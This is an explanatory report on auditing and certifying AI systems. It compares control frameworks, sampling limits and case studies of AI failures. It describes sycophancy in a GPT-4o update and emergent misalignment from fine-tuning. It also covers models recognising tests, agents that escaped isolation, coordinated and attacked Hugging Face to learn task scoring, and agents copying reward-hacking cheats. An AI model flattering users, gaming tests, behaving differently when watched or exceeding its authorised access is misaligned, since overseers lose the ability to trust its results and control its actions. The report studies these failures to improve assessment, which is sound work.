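It is as impractical to specify the shop's model completely or review it line by line as it is for the networks in cars and aircraft, and only the supplier has the weights. The shop also cannot prove that the model has no unintended functions. The model can probably write poems and give legal advice, which the shop did not ask for, and a coverage report would not reveal either ability.

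Only three of the fourteen objectives can no longer be met in the usual way, a smaller share than the 40% or so of ISO 26262's techniques for individual components that Salay and colleagues found inapplicable. ISO 26262 governs how engineers build a component, while most of the shop's list is about people, accounts and contracts. The share also depends on which objectives are chosen, so it doesn't generalize.

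The shop can recover part of what it has lost by moving some decisions out of the model. Suppose the program makes these checks whenever the model requests a refund:

```
if order.customer == logged_in_customer
   and amount <= order.paid - order.refunded
   and refunded_today + amount <= 2000:
    pay(amount)
```

The shop can specify these rules completely, and an assessor can review and test them in the usual way. Whatever the model does, no customer gets back more than they paid, and the agent cannot pay out more than $2,000 in a day, provided the login and the order records are correct. The program must also update its totals before it pays, or it could have the same flaw as the smart contract that sent money before reducing the balance. Auditors know how to look for both problems.

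David C likewise recommends putting more effort into ordinary software that limits a system's actions than into keeping malicious text away from the model. But the code above cannot check whether a vase arrived broken, so the shop has to leave that judgment to the model or a person.

### How published mappings compare

NIST plans to publish overlays that adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to particular uses of AI. The January 2026 outline covers 11 example controls. For each, NIST could change the requirement, a value that the organisation fills in (such as how often to scan for weaknesses), or the accompanying guidance. It changed the guidance for all 11 controls and one of the values, but none of the requirements.

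This supports the idea that most objectives carry over, though the line between those that do and those that need new evidence looks less sharp than in the table. Even the control for baseline configuration, roughly equivalent to version records, gained guidance on including model architectures and data pipelines. Five of the 11 controls already belong to NIST's baseline for systems of moderate impact. The other six are in the catalogue but outside that baseline, so an organisation that had met only the baseline would have extra work.

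NIST names 48 more controls that it may include, among them input validation, access enforcement and event logging. The list has no incident-response controls, which fits the sorting, because NIST assumes that organisations already run their ordinary controls. Separation of duties is also missing, although it needs new evidence for the refund agent. The outline is incomplete and covers only predictive AI, so NIST may not have needed separation of duties for systems such as a model that predicts when a pump will fail, which does not approve payments.

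The conflict is clearer over formal correspondence, another of the 48 controls, which asks developers to show, by proof as far as possible, that a formal specification agrees with the security policy. NIST has not yet written guidance on doing this for AI. It may intend the control to apply only to the surrounding software, where such a proof is feasible.

The refund agent would fit the overlay NIST plans for single agents, one of five use cases it plans to cover. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025), still listed the January outline as the latest document in late October 2026. NIST had renamed the project by then because an executive order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

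The Cloud Security Alliance's current AI Controls Matrix has 247 control objectives, including all those in its older list for cloud services (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). The older list has 207 controls (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026, *Cloud Controls Matrix and CAIQ v4.1*), so the Alliance added 40. It also renamed one group of the older controls. Thirteen of the 40 additions form a new group on model security, which covers threats such as prompt injection and theft of weights.

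By this count, 84% of the controls in the matrix existed before anyone adapted it to AI. The refund agent's table points in the same direction, but counting controls gives a locked data centre the same weight as a defence against prompt injection. The matrix also labels each control as specific to AI, specific to the cloud or relevant to both. These labels describe where a risk comes from, so an assessor cannot use them to tell whether the old evidence is still good enough.

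Bregkou also reports how many of the 247 objectives other documents already cover.

| Document | Covered | Partly covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4, from Germany's federal cybersecurity office | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST's AI risk framework and its generative-AI supplement | 18 | 119 | 110 |

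A low count can be deliberate. AIUC-1 leaves 97 of its 104 missing objectives, such as physical security, to ISO 27001 and SOC 2. The high count for ISO/IEC 42001 needs more caution. That standard has 38 listed controls besides its main clauses, so it can have 145 matches only if one broad requirement can match several detailed ones. A match shows that two documents cover the same subject, but the same evidence may not satisfy both.

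Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, makes a similar criticism of mappings between ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI risk framework and the AI Act. He finds eight subjects that all three share, including data quality, human oversight, records and suppliers. But the ISO standard governs an organisation, the NIST framework organises risk management, and the Act regulates particular systems according to their purpose. An organisation-wide data policy might satisfy an ISO auditor but not count as the record that the Act requires for a specific high-risk system.

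The three can also disagree about risk. The high-risk uses that Dhiman names from the Act do not include refunds, so most of the Act's duties would probably not apply to the shop. A risk assessment under the NIST framework might still find that the agent could lose a lot of money. Dhiman recommends keeping both results instead of averaging them, which seems right, though he has not yet tried his scheme on real organisations.

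None of Dhiman's eight subjects is a complete specification, a line-by-line review or a proof, so the comparison gives no reason to move those objectives out of the group that can no longer be met by the usual means. However, the fourteen objectives come from regimes for ordinary software and omit human oversight and data quality, which sorting the list could not have revealed.

### What sampling can replace

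For decisions that stay inside the model, the shop can run the agent on a sample of cases and estimate how often it fails. Neither code review nor structural coverage gives an assessor a failure rate.

Doctors face the same problem when a new operation has gone well every time. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that after *n* operations without a given complication, the 95% upper limit on its risk is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30. This rule extends the calculation for the 1,000 chatbot questions to other numbers of trials. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

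| Trials with no failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

One failure in 1,000 trials raises the limit from 0.3% to about 0.47%. Sampling is therefore practical for faults that the shop can tolerate a few times in a thousand, such as refusing a valid refund that a person can later approve. It is a poor way to show that something almost never happens. At ten cents a conversation, three million trials would cost $300,000, and somebody would still have to judge the results and repeat the trials after the model changed.

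The rule also requires the trials to be independent of one another and representative of real use, and both conditions are hard to meet with language models.

### Repeated trials and consistent answers

Suppose the assessor writes 100 refund cases and runs each one ten times without a failure. The upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3% if the agent's mistakes depend only on chance, because all 1,000 trials count, but 3% if they depend only on the case, because the repeats add no information. Mistakes usually depend on both, so the limit is usually between these figures.

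Kelly and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. If every try were independent, it would answer a question correctly four times in a row about 91.5% of the time (0.978⁴). The actual figure was 97.5%, because the model mostly failed the same questions every time. But failing one question only weakly predicted failure on similar ones. An assessor testing a strong model will therefore usually learn more from rewording a question than from running it again.

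Repeating each test matters more with weaker models. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested how Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, responded to each request under 20 combinations of random settings. A single run matched the majority of the 20 only 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three runs matched it 95% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that another small model seemed almost free of failures after a few runs per prompt, but no longer did after more runs. Even with its randomness setting at zero, about 5.5% of its responses were failures.

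Conversations create another kind of dependence because each step uses the text of earlier steps. An agent that misreads an order number in its second message may get the next eight wrong too. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* points out that this violates the independence that standard statistical guarantees need. An assessor who tests 100 ten-message conversations should therefore count at most 100 trials.

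Single-try accuracy also doesn't show how often a model is right every time. Kelly and colleagues arranged 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants. They ran each question six times and estimated from the results how often a model would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each. The top five models got 96% to 98% of questions right on one try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure.

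The stricter measure also separates models that otherwise look similar. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when 16 correct answers were required. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model failed every time and half from questions it failed only sometimes. The shop could use a rule or a human check for cases it knows the agent fails, but it can't pick out those cases in advance if the agent fails them unpredictably.

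These figures are not estimates of how a refund agent would perform, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had answered incorrectly, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On groups without images, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on the stricter measure. People also made mistakes. Working without tools, they correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions, one from each group. The shop should therefore compare the agent with its human staff rather than expect it to make no mistakes.

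A shop that writes its own test cases is likely to make them too easy. Its staff will write tidy requests about ordinary orders, while real customers misspell product names, attach the wrong photograph and ask about two parcels at once. Past conversations, with personal details removed, make a better sample, but they too go out of date when the shop adds a product or changes its policy.

A sample of ordinary customers doesn't represent an attacker, because an attacker searches for a message that works and then reuses it. Suppose one message in a million gets the agent to pay an undeserved refund. A test of 1,000 random messages would almost certainly show a failure rate of zero. But an attacker who finds that message can send it for every order they place and tell others about it. Until someone noticed, the daily limit in the program would still cap the loss at $2,000 a day.

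## Behaviour that checklists miss

The shop's test cases cover only the ways someone thought the refund agent could fail, and an auditor's checklist has the same limit. In a checklist audit, the auditor confirms that the items on a fixed list are present, usually from documents and samples. Those items come from past failures and from whatever else the people who wrote the list could foresee.

Suppose the checklist for the refund agent has 40 items, including a test that the agent never shows a customer somebody else's address and a record of who approved the latest version. The auditor confirms all 40. But suppose the agent also has a habit of persuading customers with valid claims that they must have broken the vase themselves. No item covers this, so the report shows 40 passes whether or not the agent does it.

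A longer checklist would help if someone could foresee the behaviour it needs to cover. Even a checklist with the right item can fail, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test, and some behaviour appears only when many agents work side by side.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million. On 28 April the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

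OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. None of its pre-launch checks measured flattery directly.

| Check before launch | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
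| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly help for malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide | OpenAI mentions no failure |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers found it slightly off |
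| Test for flattery | | OpenAI had none |

The trial with users may have been misleading as well as incomplete. People often like answers that agree with them, so flattery could have improved the ratings. OpenAI had good measurements and decided to launch despite a few experts' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

Flattery was foreseeable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave, had a whole section against it. OpenAI also had researchers working on related problems, but their work had not yet become part of the launch process. Checking that each section of the Model Spec had a test, as DO-178C demands for aircraft requirements, would have revealed that this one had none, without anyone needing to predict this particular failure.

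An auditor who sampled this launch under a management-system standard would have found tests, results and a decision by the people responsible. Unless the company's own procedure required a test of every section of the Model Spec, even a careful auditor might have had no nonconformity to report, because a missing test would have been outside the audit's scope.

### Emergent misalignment

Comparing requirements with tests would probably not have exposed the behaviour that Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, in this case 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw.

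The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the research. But it also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. Its answers to philosophical questions included the claim that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

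*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also summarises two control conditions. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code when the request gave an educational reason for wanting it. The second control is more informative because it shows that flawed code alone is not enough. The effect seems to depend on the kind of assistant that the examples imply. A teacher may show a student a security flaw, but an assistant that hides one in a customer's program is acting against the customer.

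Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, and compared the results with fine-tuning on correct answers. Wrong answers in every subject led to broad misbehaviour, while correct ones did not. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance began its list with robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones, which makes it harder to prevent the problem by having staff read through the training data.

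Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into many patterns, called features. From 2.1 million features, they identified the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour, including one that corresponds to what they call a toxic persona. Amplifying this feature in the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced the misbehaviour.

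In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) reported similar experiments on four models with public weights. By amplifying single features, they made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. The likely explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and fine-tuning on bad answers moves it towards a character who would give them, so it also picks up that character's other habits. However, in January 2026 Nature Asia still described how the behaviour spreads between tasks as unclear.

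An assessor of a fine-tuned coding assistant would test its code but might have no reason to ask for its views on humanity. According to Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), researchers asked AI safety experts beforehand to predict the result of such training, and the experts failed to do so.

The danger to an ordinary business is probably smaller than these experiments suggest, because the researchers deliberately made the training data wrong. When Wang and colleagues used text that people had written naturally, broad misbehaviour appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. They also reversed the effect of the insecure code with only 200 harmless examples. Their test for the problem has 44 questions, so a company that fine-tunes models can now check for it easily.

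### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. It matters if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, because the model can then pass every item on a checklist and still misbehave in use.

Researchers can look for this ability inside a model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier, trained on the internal activity of each of six models, that separates test prompts from ordinary ones. At each model's best layer, the classifier scored above 0.7, which means that, given one prompt of each kind, it picks out the test more than 70% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. All six models therefore contain information that helps distinguish tests from ordinary prompts, though this does not show that they act on it.

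Tests of new models give more direct cause for concern. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, tested it for misbehaviour. At a high reasoning-effort setting, Astra showed awareness that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, according to Forkast's report on the system card, the developer's published account of the model's test results. Apollo concluded, in a statement quoted by Transformer, that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

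Suppose an assessor runs 1,000 trials without a failure, and the model recognises 411 of them as tests and behaves well only for that reason. The other 589 trials still count, so the highest failure rate the assessor cannot rule out rises from 0.3% to about 0.5%. Most assessors could accept that increase. However, the true share of recognised tests may be higher, because Astra puts less of its awareness into words than earlier models did, as Transformer notes. The recognised trials are also unlikely to be a random selection. A scenario in which a model could blackmail its operator matters more than a routine refund and is easier to recognise as staged.

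In October 2025 Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic explained in the system card that the model often recognised the scenarios as tests, and that the company did not trust the results to represent real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). In June 2026 it described its Mythos 5 model's awareness of being tested as significant and "not always verbalized".

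Awareness of being tested seems to affect some behaviours more than others. Anthropic studied this in an earlier model by suppressing the internal patterns linked to being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a guide to the company's April 2026 system card, the model then cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. Ordinary tests had therefore probably made the model look safer against misuse than it was. The small change in deception is mildly reassuring, though suppressing these patterns may not be the same as making the model treat a situation as real.

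A standards committee might want to add an item that limits evaluation awareness itself. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) shows why this would be difficult. Researchers measure this ability by mixing records of tests with records of ordinary use and asking a model which is which. In their tests, 11.25% of the variation in scores came from which model had written the ordinary records, and this choice could change the models' ranking. A question that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. A developer whose model failed such an item could therefore reasonably blame the method.

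The benchmark may be more useful for choosing tests, because it also measures how easily models recognise each existing test. An assessor could drop the ones that models recognise most easily.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It gave each AI agent a separate task and tried to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, an independent evaluator, carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research.

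The agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the tasks so that they could pass without solving them. Many had little chance of passing honestly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from those 198.

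Much of the behaviour came from the agents acting as a group. METR found that they reached milestones none could have reached alone, partly because some ran experiments that risked their own tasks to get information for the others. OpenAI describes an agent that paused after recognising that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the others from transferring private data. An assessor who had tested these agents one at a time might have seen a fair amount of good judgement and missed how they influenced each other.

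Even the investigators had not expected this. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of them recalls assuming that the attack came from one initial agent or from a test designed for several agents.

Other parts of the incident were more ordinary. OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning and flag misconduct, but it did not run them on these evaluations. Any checklist could include a check that the monitors run everywhere the model does. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. One internal team had noticed agents leaving messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

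OpenAI ran the agents without many of the safeguards it applies to its commercial products. When it later repeated this kind of evaluation with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. An outside assessor could therefore have assessed the commercial product accurately and still missed the danger in the research environment. If a developer's certificate covers only commercial products, an incident like this shows a gap in the certificate's scope rather than carelessness by the auditor.

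METR's investigation was also limited. OpenAI had it cover 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and six days on the premises, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

### How cheating spreads between agents

The intrusion was a single event with many causes. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to isolate one possible cause, that agents copy misconduct from each other.

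Each agent had to write a short program that would pass a set of tests, but one of the tests was faulty, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade workarounds and required agents to report any task they could not complete. An honest agent would submit a correct program that failed one test, or report the fault. A cheating agent might write a program that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it. In most experiments, agents could also read a shared record of what their teammates had submitted.

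The main experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The rates below come from several of them.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| An empty record, and a sentence saying that work that passes the tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
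| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

An assessor who tested these agents individually would have expected cheating in about 7% of cases. But nearly all of the agents would have cheated in a team with one accepted cheat on record, even though the model and the rule against cheating were the same.

Vaid suggests that agents may copy an accepted cheat because it looks like permission, or because it shows them a method that works. Adding one line that reversed the acceptance made copying less common without hiding the method, which supports the first explanation. But about a third of agents cheated even after seeing the reviewer reject the cheat, which supports the second. Both explanations are probably partly right.

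Being in a team did not cause the first cheats. When Vaid gave single agents the sentence about acceptance, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record and no such sentence. A company could easily include that sentence in its instructions without realising that it undermines the rule against cheating.

The automated test, itself a control, made matters worse by accepting bad work where other agents could see it. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes further, hidden tests. Warnings from honest agents also helped, but mostly before a cheat was accepted. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, compared with 82% when the cheat was recorded as accepted.

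Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents where each agent could see six neighbours' work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But the cheating did not always last. When the agents in these networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

Other models varied. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Vaid warns against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because other researchers found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the rates do not predict how often agents cheat in a real company. They still give an assessor good reason to test agents in the kind of team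 where they will work.

### Responsibility in a team of agents

Agents can also do worse in a team even when none of them cheats. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs, a single agent built the program, and in others, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents, all using the same model.

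The task had two conflicting goals. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500. With 28 sepsis cases among 100 test patients, the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be $1,445. The agents therefore had to either exceed the budget or miss more than 5% of sepsis cases.

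Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models. It was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and only about 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, about 3 points. An assessor therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability, or even from how a team of the same model did on another task.

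Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program as a whole, and so less likely to notice that it missed patients. Those that noticed were more likely to leave the problem alone because it was outside their assigned part. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but the link was much weaker in the news task. Another Claude model judged the agents' conduct from their transcripts and had to quote evidence, but it also had each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgement.

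The researchers then tried ways to close the gap. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer agent that it was responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably help either. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. Combining two measures worked best. The manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and one agent became safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. Teams with both measures usually came close to the single agent's results or exceeded them.

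These findings partly support management-system standards, which also require a company to name the people responsible and write down its aims. The findings give less support to audits that count completed reviews. In the teams with reviewers, every part of the program could have an approval on file while the whole program sent patients with sepsis home.

The gap reflects different choices as well as different levels of diligence, because a program can always catch more cases by treating more people at greater cost. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as the standard. That seems reasonable here, since the task description said a missed case was fatal, but in another setting the team's cheaper choice might be better. The researchers tested only Claude models.

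### The case for checklists

Despite these failures, most systems would be worse off without checklists. Many faults are ordinary, such as a former employee who can still log in, a password in an agent's instructions or a bridge that depends on a single verifier. An auditor can find each of these in minutes without exceptional skill, and two auditors will usually agree. In the Hugging Face incident, an inventory of where the monitors ran could have led to a much earlier alarm.

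Checklists also improve as companies add items after failures. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI began adding tests for flattery to its launch process. After the intrusion, it required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. A company that adds such items can catch a repeat of a known failure whenever it changes a model, and other companies can copy them without first experiencing the failure themselves.

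An added checklist item is most reliable when it covers something an auditor can observe directly, like whether a monitor is running. Items about a model's behaviour are harder to interpret. OpenAI built a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. However, Apollo discounted its own Astra results because of the model's evaluation awareness, and a critic's post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, cites this as one reason to doubt the new test.

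Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised the card to add that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### What open-ended testing adds

In open-ended testing, skilled people explore a system without a fixed checklist and follow up whatever looks odd. They can find a behaviour before anyone has a name for it. OpenAI's expert testers had no instructions to look for flattery and no score for it, but some still noticed that something was wrong with the update. The automated tests and the user trial did not indicate a problem.

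Testers can miss rare behaviour because they see few conversations. If 20 people each test a chatbot for 40 hours and hold six conversations an hour, they will hold 4,800 conversations. A fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations has about a 5% chance of turning up in that test. If 500 million people then have one conversation each, it will turn up about 5,000 times. To catch such faults, a company needs to monitor the system in use and make it easy for users to complain.

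A tester at a keyboard also can't reproduce 1,200 agents working together for days. Developers can run large groups of agents in a simulated workplace, but someone must then read the results, and METR had trouble doing that even after the event. A model may recognise an expert tester as easily as it recognises an automated test. Reading the model's written reasoning helps with both problems, though perhaps only for a limited time. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade monitors when researchers told it to.

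Assessors can also look inside the model for problems that nobody thought to test for. Wang and colleagues found that their toxic-persona feature sometimes became more active during training before their ordinary tests showed any misbehaviour, and they suggest using such features as an early warning. An outside assessor would need deep access to the model to do this, and would still be looking for patterns that researchers had already linked to bad behaviour.

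Open-ended findings are also easy to overrule. A tester's comment that a model "feels slightly off" gives no rate or threshold, so OpenAI's managers had little to weigh against good scores. The company has since promised to block launches based on such signals even when the measurements look good. An auditor would also find it hard to act on such a comment, because no standard requires a model to feel right. But a standard could require a company to record its testers' doubts and have a named person answer each one before launch. An auditor could check the records for this, even when no checklist covers the behaviour in question.

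## Changes made after the audit

An assessment before launch describes the system only as it was then, even if the assessor finds every fault. A car can pass its yearly inspection in March and have worn brakes by December, so every assessment needs a limit on how long people may rely on it. Ideally, that limit would depend on how fast the system changes, how much harm an unnoticed change could do, and what another assessment would cost.

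ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, sets a three-year certification cycle unless a particular scheme specifies another. Some certifiers had been issuing one-year certificates to make sure that clients paid for the next audit. In March 2026, European Accreditation told them that the certificate must show the three-year cycle. It had earlier confirmed that certifiers must also audit each client at least once every calendar year.

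Other regimes tie the result to a version or a past period. Smart-contract auditors name the version of the code they reviewed, and a SOC 2 Type II report covers months that have already ended. The reader has to find out what has changed since.

### One certificate and 23 models

Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on 13 January 2025, so a three-year cycle starting then would end in January 2028. The company released 23 Claude models between that announcement and 3 December 2026, according to *Model deprecations*, its list of current and retired models.

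| Period | Models released | Number |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | Sonnet 3.7 (February), Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 (May) | 3 |
| July to December 2025 | Opus 4.1 (August), Sonnet 4.5 (September), Haiku 4.5 (October), Opus 4.5 (November) | 4 |
| January to June 2026 | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 (February), Opus 4.7 (April), Opus 4.8 (May), Mythos Preview (by June), Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 (June) | 8 |
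| July to 3 December 2026 | Opus 5 (July), Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 (September), Haiku 5.5 (October), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November) | 8 |

The total falls to 20 if each numbered Fable and Mythos pair counts as one model. At the 2026 pace, it would reach about 40 before the cycle ends. By 20 April 2026, 15 months into the cycle, Anthropic had retired every model it was selling on the day of the announcement.

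The certificate remains valid, and frequent releases give the auditors more records to sample, but the sample may be small. If the company skipped a test on one of its 16 releases from 2026 and the auditors examine 3 of the 16, they have about a 19% chance of picking the release with the skipped test.

### Five kinds of change

An AI product can change in several ways besides getting a new model. The shop in the earlier example could connect its refund agent to a new database or rewrite the agent's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. The supplier could alter the model without changing its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. Customers could also start asking the agent for legal advice, which would change the risk even if the product stayed the same.

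The older regimes differ in which of these changes call for a new assessment.

| Change | Management-system audit | Safety-critical software standard | Code audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | No; the next yearly audit may sample the release | Yes; the developer must verify the new network | No; the program is the same |
| New system prompt | No | Yes, if the prompt is part of the approved software | Only if the auditors had the prompt in scope, and then by choice |
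| New tools or data sources | Only if they fall outside the certified scope | Yes | New code is outside the old report, but a new audit is optional |
| Supplier alters the model under the same name | No | Yes; the approval covers a frozen version | No |
| Users find new uses | Only if the company changes the scope | Yes, once the developer adopts the use as a function | No |

The software standards are the strictest, but a chatbot vendor could hardly follow them at its present pace of releases. Anthropic's *Release notes* for 12 November 2026 announce that Claude can join some customers' video calls, take notes and produce documents. This gave Claude a new source of data and new ways to use that data, three days after the release of Fable 5.2.

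A code audit is the least suitable regime to reuse for AI, because most changes made to an AI system after the audit need no new code. Smart contract developers have to add code to create this kind of unaudited risk.

A customer can guard against silent changes by asking the supplier for a fixed version, but only while the supplier offers it. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. It gave notice for Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 and retired it on 30 November, so customers had two months to choose a replacement and repeat their tests. The tests may also need to change, because Anthropic's newer models reject any non-default value for temperature, the setting that controls randomness. An assessor who used to set it to zero for steadier results can't do that with these models.

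### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed answer to this problem. Normally, the maker of a medical device needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets the maker submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can make the planned changes without seeking another authorisation.

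The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) divides a plan into three parts. The first lists the intended changes, which should be few and specific. The second is a protocol for each change, covering the new data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the maker will release the update and tell users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together. A table links every change to its methods, much as traceability links a requirement to code.

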